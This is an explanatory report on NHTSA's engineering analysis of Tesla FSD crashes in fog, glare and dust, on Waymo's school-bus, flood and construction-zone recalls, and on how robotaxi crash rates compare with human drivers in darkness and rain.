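On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002). That day it issued two summaries, one closing the preliminary evaluation and the other opening the engineering analysis. Both are titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the title NHTSA had used in 2024.

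| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Newest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its view has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The number of cars includes all those equipped with FSD, whether or not they have crashed. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

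NHTSA first investigated whether FSD could cope with poor visibility. The alleged defect is now mainly that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. This change could affect the outcome, because Tesla could fix the newer defect with better warnings even if the cameras still couldn't detect a car in fog.

According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a safety recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. On that schedule, this one would end by September 2027. An October 2026 overview by Digital Trends mentions no recall or closure, and neither appears to have happened by December.

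### Glare, fog and dust, but not ordinary night or rain

The conditions in these crashes were sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". A footnote adds that a car may be able to clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. The agency kept this definition in 2026.

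The nine crashes therefore don't measure how often FSD fails at night or in rain. NHTSA's summaries don't give the time of day or weather for each crash, so some may have happened after dark. But darkness was not why NHTSA included them.

The footnote also makes wipers and headlights sound more effective than they were in AAA's track tests, where some cars with their wipers or low beams on still hit the dummies. Because the footnote says "may", NHTSA could still include heavy rain or darkness that a car can't clear, but it doesn't name either as a cause of these crashes.

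Glare, fog and dust, like darkness, can leave a camera with too little signal for training to help. Glare can fill part of the image with white. Fog and dust scatter light from a distant car before it reaches the lens.

### Detecting that the camera cannot see

Tesla developed its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began removing radar. The system is meant to detect when conditions impair the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

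Recognizing poor visibility is a different task from recognizing objects. If a detector reports nothing ahead, the road may be empty or the camera may be unable to see what is there. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stopped car is ahead, and the detector misses 1% of stopped cars in clear air and 80% in fog. When it reports nothing, the chance that a car is there is about 1 in 10,000 in clear air and about 1 in 125 in fog. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so the planner needs separate information about visibility.

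The detector's confidence scores don't solve this problem, because they apply only to objects it has found. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, a network's confidence was similarly useless for finding the parts of dark images that people could not make out. Fog also hides objects gradually with distance. Fog that leaves an object 100 metres away with 5% of its contrast leaves one at 50 metres with about 22% and one at 10 metres with about 74%. The road just in front of the car can therefore look nearly normal when a car farther ahead has almost disappeared.

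Radar would make it easier to detect when camera images are unreliable, because it passes through fog and dust much better than visible light does and is not affected by sun glare. A mismatch between the radar and the cameras would be a direct warning sign. Without radar, the software has to detect the problem from the camera images alone.

Training can help a model detect poor visibility. A car hidden in fog may leave nothing in the image to learn from, but fog, glare and dust are themselves visible, and a model could learn to recognize them from a large set of labelled examples. Tesla's fleet data may therefore be more useful for detecting poor visibility than for detecting the objects hidden by it.

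### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. The agency does not say how many crashes involved each failure. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is unclear from the summaries whether these crashes are among the nine.

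An alert helps only if the driver has enough time to respond. Suppose fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 50 metres away. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time only if the car is travelling at about 36 mph or less. Software that starts braking equally hard after half a second can stop in time from about 52 mph or less. At motorway speeds, the car needs to warn the driver or slow down before any obstacle appears.

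In 2024 Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing the message from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers. Tesla has not publicly said that it made the change because of false alarms. If the old alert often sounded without cause, a quieter one might be sensible, since drivers learn to ignore false alarms.

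### An update that might have affected three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not say that the crash prompted the update.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Those three might still have happened, because a driver can react too slowly even to an earlier warning. Electrek's conclusion that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes is reasonable, but NHTSA does not report why Tesla left out the other six, and Tesla may have been unable to tell whether the update would have affected some of them.

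NHTSA is concerned about both the system Tesla first released and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla has also announced a change to the cameras' processing, called direct photon counting, and said in April 2025 that this eliminated the loss of performance from glare. The name suggests that the software uses brightness readings taken directly from the sensor, before the usual processing turns them into a picture. If so, it could preserve faint differences that the processing discards, which might also help at night. It could not recover detail where sunlight had pushed the sensor to its maximum reading, or light that fog had scattered away from the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

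### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD on. NHTSA believes Tesla may therefore have underreported the relevant crashes during parts of the period under investigation. The agency does not estimate the number of any unreported crashes.

Seven of the nine crashes have a reference number under the Standing General Order. NHTSA lists the manufacturer as the source for the other two, so the agency apparently did not learn of every case through the reporting order alone.

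NHTSA has also changed its definition of a relevant crash. In 2024 it counted crashes in which FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and in 2026 it shortened the window to 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver took over from FSD 20 seconds before impact would meet only the older definition. The count also leaves out cases where FSD missed something in fog and an attentive driver braked in time.

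If Tesla could not reliably identify crashes that happened with FSD on, it may also have missed some of the recordings most useful for training. NHTSA's summaries do not address whether this problem affected Tesla's training data.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks for measurements that Tesla has never published, such as the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The listed conditions do not include rain or darkness. These distances would measure perception more directly than a crash count.

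NHTSA also asks about two versions of the software that decides when the cameras' view is too poor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests:

- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases
- the threshold for triggering a warning, and any changes to it
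- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the software

With these answers, NHTSA could check whether Tesla had too few examples of poor visibility or set the threshold too high. NHTSA also asked how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether this made the software miss more real problems.

During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to design changes in degradation detection. The agency's request for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports has drawn more attention than its other requests.

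The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches situations cameras miss. The document's title fits that interpretation but doesn't show what Tesla tested or concluded. A comparison of the same drives with and without radar would be much stronger evidence than a few striking incidents, because it would help separate the benefit of another sensor from the benefit of more training.

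Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's questions. The agency extended that deadline for some of the questions and kept it for the rest, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No public version of Tesla's answers appears to be available.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has said little in public about the investigation. It did not respond to a request for comment when the case opened, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Under Investigation by NHTSA*. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first answers secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to damage Tesla's brand.

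Tesla's later answers are also private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says there is no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole response. Another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and one from March 2026 covers data on eight. Outsiders therefore can't check Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes, though the company may have good commercial reasons for keeping it private.

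Musk told Electrek that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information and that cameras alone are safer. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this, saying that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

Tesla also maintains that the driver is responsible. In April 2024 it told NHTSA that its owner's manual, in-car display and videos make clear that FSD does not make the car autonomous and that the driver must stay vigilant. NHTSA replied the following month that some of Tesla's social media posts conflicted with this message by endorsing videos of inattentive drivers. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla whether 15 of its public statements were accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver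 who believes such statements may be slower to take over when an alert finally appears.

### Does a huge fleet solve the problem?

In one of the 15 statements, Tesla makes the case for fleet data directly. It says its cars around the world drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

At that rate, the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day. If only one mile in 1,000 involved fog, glare or dust, Tesla's cars would drive about 206,000 miles in those conditions daily. Too few chances to record them therefore probably does not explain the crashes. Tesla's conclusion does not follow from its mileage, because FSD failed to cope even with conditions that NHTSA calls common.

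The crashes don't show which part of the process failed. Tesla may have uploaded or labelled too few useful recordings, the images may have contained too little information, or the software may have detected the problem but warned too late. NHTSA has asked for video of each crash, which could help tell these explanations apart. If a person can make out the vehicle ahead in the original camera footage, better training might have allowed FSD to detect it. Otherwise, the remedy would have to be another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning.

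The nine crashes also can't show how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, because there is no count of the miles it has driven in such conditions. Suppose FSD drove 5 billion miles during the period. Nine crashes would mean one every 5.6 million miles if 1% of those miles were in poor visibility, but one every 560,000 miles if only 0.1% were. Any unreported crashes would make both distances shorter.

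Tesla's answers may not settle this. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by visibility, weather or time of day. Even complete mileage figures would therefore not show the crash rate in fog or how it compares with that of human drivers in the same fog.

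## Two Waymo recalls: stopped school buses and flooded roads

Unlike Tesla's FSD, Waymo's driving system uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo also owns its whole fleet and can update every car within about two weeks. Even so, between December 2025 and June 2026 it decided to issue three safety recalls, over stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. The school bus and flooded road recalls mainly concern what the cars did after detecting the hazard.

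### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

US school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign, called a stop arm, from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In Austin, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early.

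According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove on because clearing the path took priority over remaining stopped.

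The error was in how the car responded. It appeared only after the car had recognized the school bus and begun to yield to it, so more pictures of school buses would not have corrected the error.

The defect also shows a risk of frequent updates. Waymo says an older feature for priority vehicles caused this behaviour only after the company changed another part of the software. Developers can look for such side effects by rerunning recorded school bus encounters before each release, but the recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the August release.

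Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars in November. The company believed the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the violations continued.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First of six violations that Atlanta's schools recorded by mid-November |
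| 20 August | Waymo releases the software it later blames |
| 22 September | First known case of the defect |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the correction |
| 1 December | Violation in Austin |
| Early December | Waymo collects data on school buses in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Violations in Austin |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Violations in Austin |
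| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the correction |

### Did the correction help?

In a letter dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin Independent School District complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded happened after Waymo promised, on 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But NewsNation dates the latest of those five violations to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the updates, so the cars may not have had them yet.

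The later cases are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that the total number of cases had reached 24 by mid-January.

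That makes five violations in the eight weeks after the installation, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 a week. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer, so the count is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement" but does not establish it. Calculating a useful failure rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. NHTSA has asked for that figure, but it is not public.

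An assistant chief of the district's police force told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers the force cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its cars together probably encounter far more buses than any one driver does. But the cars run the same software, so a working fix should prevent the same mistake across the fleet.

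In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to check whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency says most of the incidents it identified came after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and almost a year has passed since, so this doesn't show that the problem got worse. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't compare the incident rates before and after the correction.

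Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, and citations usually depend on bus cameras. If the improvement is real, a later change to the software or Waymo's operations may explain it better than the November correction, since violations were still happening in January.

### Recognition, behaviour and light

The defect Waymo described cannot explain every violation. Atlanta's first violation was in May, three months before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but the two school districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November.

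NewsNation described videos that show different mistakes. Some cars stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, as the recall report describes. Others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms before stopping abruptly beside it. Those cars may have recognized the bus or its signals too late, though a late decision to brake would look the same on video.

In the Atlanta case that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came from the right side of the bus and turned left across its front. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop arm were not visible. If so, the bus hid the signals, and better night vision would not have revealed them. But there were other clues that the bus was unloading. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the car passed near children getting off and passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the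 front of the bus.

Another case involved both uncertain recognition and human error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this sequence as preliminary. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

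That incident happened at 7:55 a.m. in daylight, with clear weather and a dry road, so the failure did not require darkness or rain. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports another violation in the early hours of 19 December. Darkness could have made the bus or the people crossing harder to see, but it also makes flashing lights stand out. There is no public breakdown of the violations by lighting conditions, but NHTSA has asked Waymo for the local time of each, which would make a breakdown possible.

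### Four hours with seven buses

In early December the Austin school district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport service, said two or three more violations followed.

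Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned. This suggests that Waymo saw recognizing the signals as part of the problem. Warning lights flash, so a single camera frame can catch them while they are off, and the software has to combine several frames to tell that they are active. Examples from different manufacturers' buses could help it do this.

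The session is a weak test of whether more training data works. Waymo has not published the number of recordings or said whether or when it retrained a model on them. The next violations came within days, possibly before any retrained model had reached the cars. The video also offers little variety, because its four hours contain many thousands of frames but only seven buses in one place.

The recordings were even less likely to correct the defect behind the recall. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops and then continues. To learn to keep waiting, a planner needs examples of whole encounters, including other drivers who seem to want the car out of the way. Recordings of buses in a car park can supply these only if people stage the traffic too. An explicit rule that the car must not move while the stop arm is out requires no such examples,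 though the car still has to detect the arm.

### Detecting the water and driving in

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood then swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

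Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow but not stop for floodwater on higher-speed roads. This was mainly a failure of response, since the car detected the danger early enough to slow down but its software kept it moving forward. Perception was probably imperfect too, because floodwater hides the road and the car may not have detected how deep it was.

A car that is unsure about the depth can compare the two possible mistakes. It should stop if:

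chance that the water is impassable × harm of driving in > harm of stopping

In an invented example, driving into impassable water does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a quiet street, so the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 0.1%. On a fast road, another vehicle might hit the stopped car from behind. If stopping there does 20 times as much harm as on the quiet street, the threshold rises to 2%, which is still low. The defect affected only higher-speed roads, so Waymo's software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping there, but the recall report does not explain the cause.

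Training on more recordings of floods could help the car estimate water depth more accurately, for instance from how high the water reaches on kerbs and parked cars. But it would not fix a planner that keeps driving despite a substantial risk.

### A remedy made of maps and weather rules

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive. New weather rules kept them away from higher-speed roads when flood risk was elevated, and map changes excluded some locations. These restrictions did not correct the faulty response. On 11 May, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the permanent remedy was still under development and that the company had to file an amended report describing it.

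The restrictions did not keep every car out of floods. On 20 May a Waymo car in Atlanta drove through several flooded roads and left its passenger, a newspaper reporter, stranded. A video from that week's storms shows another Waymo car stalled in water almost up to its headlights. AccuWeather does not give the roads' speed limits, so these cars may have been on slower streets that the interim remedy did not cover. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

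It is unclear whether Waymo has released a permanent remedy. In *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, which the Los Angeles Times published after the recall, the company said it was working on additional software safeguards. The newspaper mentioned those plans again in November 2026, in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, but did not report that Waymo had finished the work.

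### The San Francisco storm

On 18 November 2026 a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, nearly the city's average for the month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that, according to the mayor, at least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets. One blocked the lane with the shallowest water. Another stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and after half an hour of failed attempts, Waymo's staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane.

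Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the whole service only after 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking streets, and resumed it the next day.

The cars' behaviour was less dangerous than driving into a deep flood, but it may still have been wrong. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Stopping before the water is cautious, but a car that stops in the middle of a flooded junction has already driven in, and may have detected the danger too late or broken down.

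Stopping also does more harm when several cars do it at once, because five stopped taxis can block routes that ambulances need while other streets are under water. This raises the harm of stopping in the formula above and makes it more important for the car to turn round or pull off the road, but it does not justify entering water that could sweep the car away.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm. The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Pausing the service avoids both kinds of harm but leaves people without it.

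### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's third recall involved both failures to recognize freeway construction zones and wrong responses to them. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognized and entered planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

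Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software of all its driverless cars in the second half of June. The update was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones higher priority and slow a car that might be inside one. More training examples of ramp signs and cones could help with recognition. The other two changes concern how the car responds, although Waymo does not say which changes it made by training and which by rewriting rules.

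On 17 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere. According to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026), the incidents behind the order included three cars entering an active construction zone and another trying to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. WSB Radio does not date them, so we cannot tell from them whether the June update failed.

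### Remote help as a substitute for training

Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote help for rare events. This help can reduce the share of encounters that a car mishandles, but only if the car requests it. The car in Austin requested help on 12 January. The report on the San Antonio flood mentions no request, although the car had detected a possible danger. A planner that treats slowing down as a sufficient response would not trigger a request.

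The remote worker also has to answer correctly. Suppose a fleet sends 400 questions a week about buses with active signals, and remote workers wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times. If the cars always obey, they commit two violations a week. Asking a second worker helps only if the two don't make the same mistake from the same video. Waiting longer for a school bus usually does little harm, so the car could also stay stopped whenever its own sensors still detect a possible stop arm. A month before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars and remote workers decide when to pass a stopped bus.

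Finally, enough workers must be available when many cars need help at once. Cars in one city face the same storm, so their requests arrive together. In an invented example, 20 workers normally receive 120 requests an hour, each lasting 2 minutes, which keeps four of them busy on average. If a storm leaves 200 cars needing 10 minutes of help each, they need 100 minutes to help them all. A power cut can have a similar effect. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco junctions after the traffic lights failed, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

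### What weather limits require

Weather limits make dangerous encounters less frequent but don't improve how the car handles them. They can protect people before engineers find a permanent fix, and they work even when water completely hides the road.

But the warning has to arrive before the road floods. A citywide forecast may not show which underpass will flood, and blocked drains can flood a street marked as safe on the map. Waymo says that it uses forecasts, official alerts and live weather conditions, and that it is limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. After a warning, cars already carrying passengers also need enough time and a dry route to leave the road.

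The company must then choose how high to set the forecast threshold for pausing service. Suppose streets flood on 5 days a year, and the company pauses service on 20 days, including 4 of those 5. It pauses unnecessarily on 16 days and still operates during one flood. A lower threshold might catch the fifth flood but would cause more unnecessary pauses. On any flood day that the forecast misses, safety again depends on how the car responds to the water.

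Keeping robotaxis off the road during floods also reduces the data available for training and testing a better response, because a parked car records no examples of deep water. Waymo can get some of this data from human-driven cars or generated scenes, but drivers can't safely enter deep water to measure where a car would fail, and a simulator would have to reproduce both the sensor data and the force of the flood.

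## What crash records show about darkness and rain

Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, according to both the company and an independent study. It is harder to tell whether that advantage shrinks in darkness or rain, because no operator appears to publish how many miles its cars drive in those conditions. Companies and police record the light and weather at each crash, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates without the mileage.

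### A matched comparison of crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) made the most direct attempt to compare automated cars with human drivers by driving condition, in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Nature Communications). They collected reports of 1,099 crashes of cars with automated driving, 1,001 of cars with driver assistance, and 35,113 of human-driven vehicles in California.

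For its main result, the study used 548 of the automated-driving crashes, all from California. It matched each to five human-driven crashes at the same place and time of day, on the same type of road and day of the week. If a place had too few human-driven crashes, the study used similar places up to 5 miles away. It used five matches because a sixth barely changed the estimates.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
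|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the condition was more common among the automated cars' crashes than among the matched crashes of human-driven cars, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, but did not test, that automated cars' sensors adapt too slowly to changing light at dawn and dusk, and that radar helps the cars in rain.

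The study has no result for full darkness. Matching by time of day compares a crash at 11 p.m. only with other late-evening crashes, which removes most of the difference between day and night. The light at a given hour also changes with the season, and 6 p.m. may be light in June, dusk in March and dark in December. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not mention matching by month, so the dawn and dusk result may partly reflect the season of the crashes.

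The figure of 5.25 is probably also based on very few crashes. Only 3.5% of all the crashes involving automation happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of those involving human drivers. If the share was similar in the matched sample, about 19 of the 548 crashes were at dawn or dusk.

In the unmatched data, rain was falling in 11% of the crashes involving automation and 5% of those involving human-driven vehicles. But the 11% combines automated driving with driver assistance, and people use the two in different places and weather. Judging from the gap that Abdel-Aty and Ding report between these two kinds of system, the share for automated driving alone was about 4.5%, close to the figure for human-driven vehicles.

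Abdel-Aty and Ding's percentages imply that a human was driving the automated car in about 44% of the 319 rear-end crashes with human-driven vehicles in their data. They do not mention removing such cases from the matched sample.

The crashes were also reported unequally. California requires companies testing automated cars to report any crash that damages property, while the data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. Minor damage such as a scratched bumper is therefore recorded for test cars but usually not for private cars.

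### Why an odds ratio is not a crash rate

The comparison's greatest weakness is that it has no mileage by condition. The odds ratio for dusk combines two things:

odds ratio = relative effect of dusk on the crash rate × relative amount of driving at dusk

The odds ratio is the product of two terms. The first is how much dusk raises the crash rate of automated cars, divided by how much it raises the crash rate of human drivers. The second is the automated cars' ratio of dusk miles to other miles, divided by the same ratio for human drivers. If automated cars did 10% of their driving at dusk and people did 5%, the second term would be about 2.1. An odds ratio of 5.25 would then mean that dusk raised the automated cars' crash rate about 2.5 times as much as it raised the human rate.

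Even if the whole 5.25 came from the first term, automated cars might still crash less often than people at dusk. For example, if they crashed one-tenth as often as people at other times, they would crash about half as often as people at dusk.

The rain result has the same problem. Companies that rarely tested their cars in rain would have few crashes in it, however well or badly the cars handled it. If automated cars' ratio of rainy to dry miles was a third of human drivers' ratio, that alone would produce an odds ratio of about 0.33.

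*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* cites an earlier study of road-test crashes that also found that automated cars adapt poorly to low light. The two results make light worth investigating, but they come largely from older test cars and don't show how much more often automated cars crash at dusk.

### Waymo's crash rates

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

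The following breakdown by crash type, also from Waymo, covers 220.6 million miles through March 2026. The expected numbers come from the human benchmark.

| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
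| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes two earlier versions of this comparison that Waymo's researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

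Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

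Waymo breaks its results down by city and crash type, but apparently not by light or weather. Pedestrian crashes would be especially useful for studying the effect of darkness, since the track tests showed that an unlit pedestrian can be much harder to detect. But six pedestrian injury crashes are too few to divide into day and night. If three of them happened at night, that count would be consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.

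### Adjusting the human benchmark

A fair benchmark has to allow for where and when the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average for the city is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should instead be compared with an average weighted towards downtown:

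0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles

A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate only 17% lower than the city average, but 50% lower than the area-weighted average. Waymo weights its benchmark by area this way, using police records from the counties where it operates. It also excludes freeways and, for injury crashes, adds an estimate of the 32% that people do not report to police.

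The same weighting would work for time of day if anyone knew how many miles people drive in each area at each hour. Waymo says it has only annual averages for human mileage, so it does not make this adjustment. It also says crash rates are usually higher late at night than by day. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than the published figure, while a smaller share would make the advantage smaller. Using local records accounts for some differences in climate, but it does not match human and Waymo driving hour by hour for rain.

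Choices like these can change the result considerably. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for IIHS, the insurers' research institute. They calculated a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 7.25. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. But that adjustment raises the human rate by only about half, so most of the difference must come from other choices, such as the area covered and the weighting. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by Teoh and colleagues' figures, and 90% fewer by its own.

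Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had no occupants. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes with injuries. Crash counts that include property damage avoid this problem, though they depend more on who reports minor damage.

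### The federal reports by light and road surface

Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order for incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police. Only 22% of 736 incidents met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

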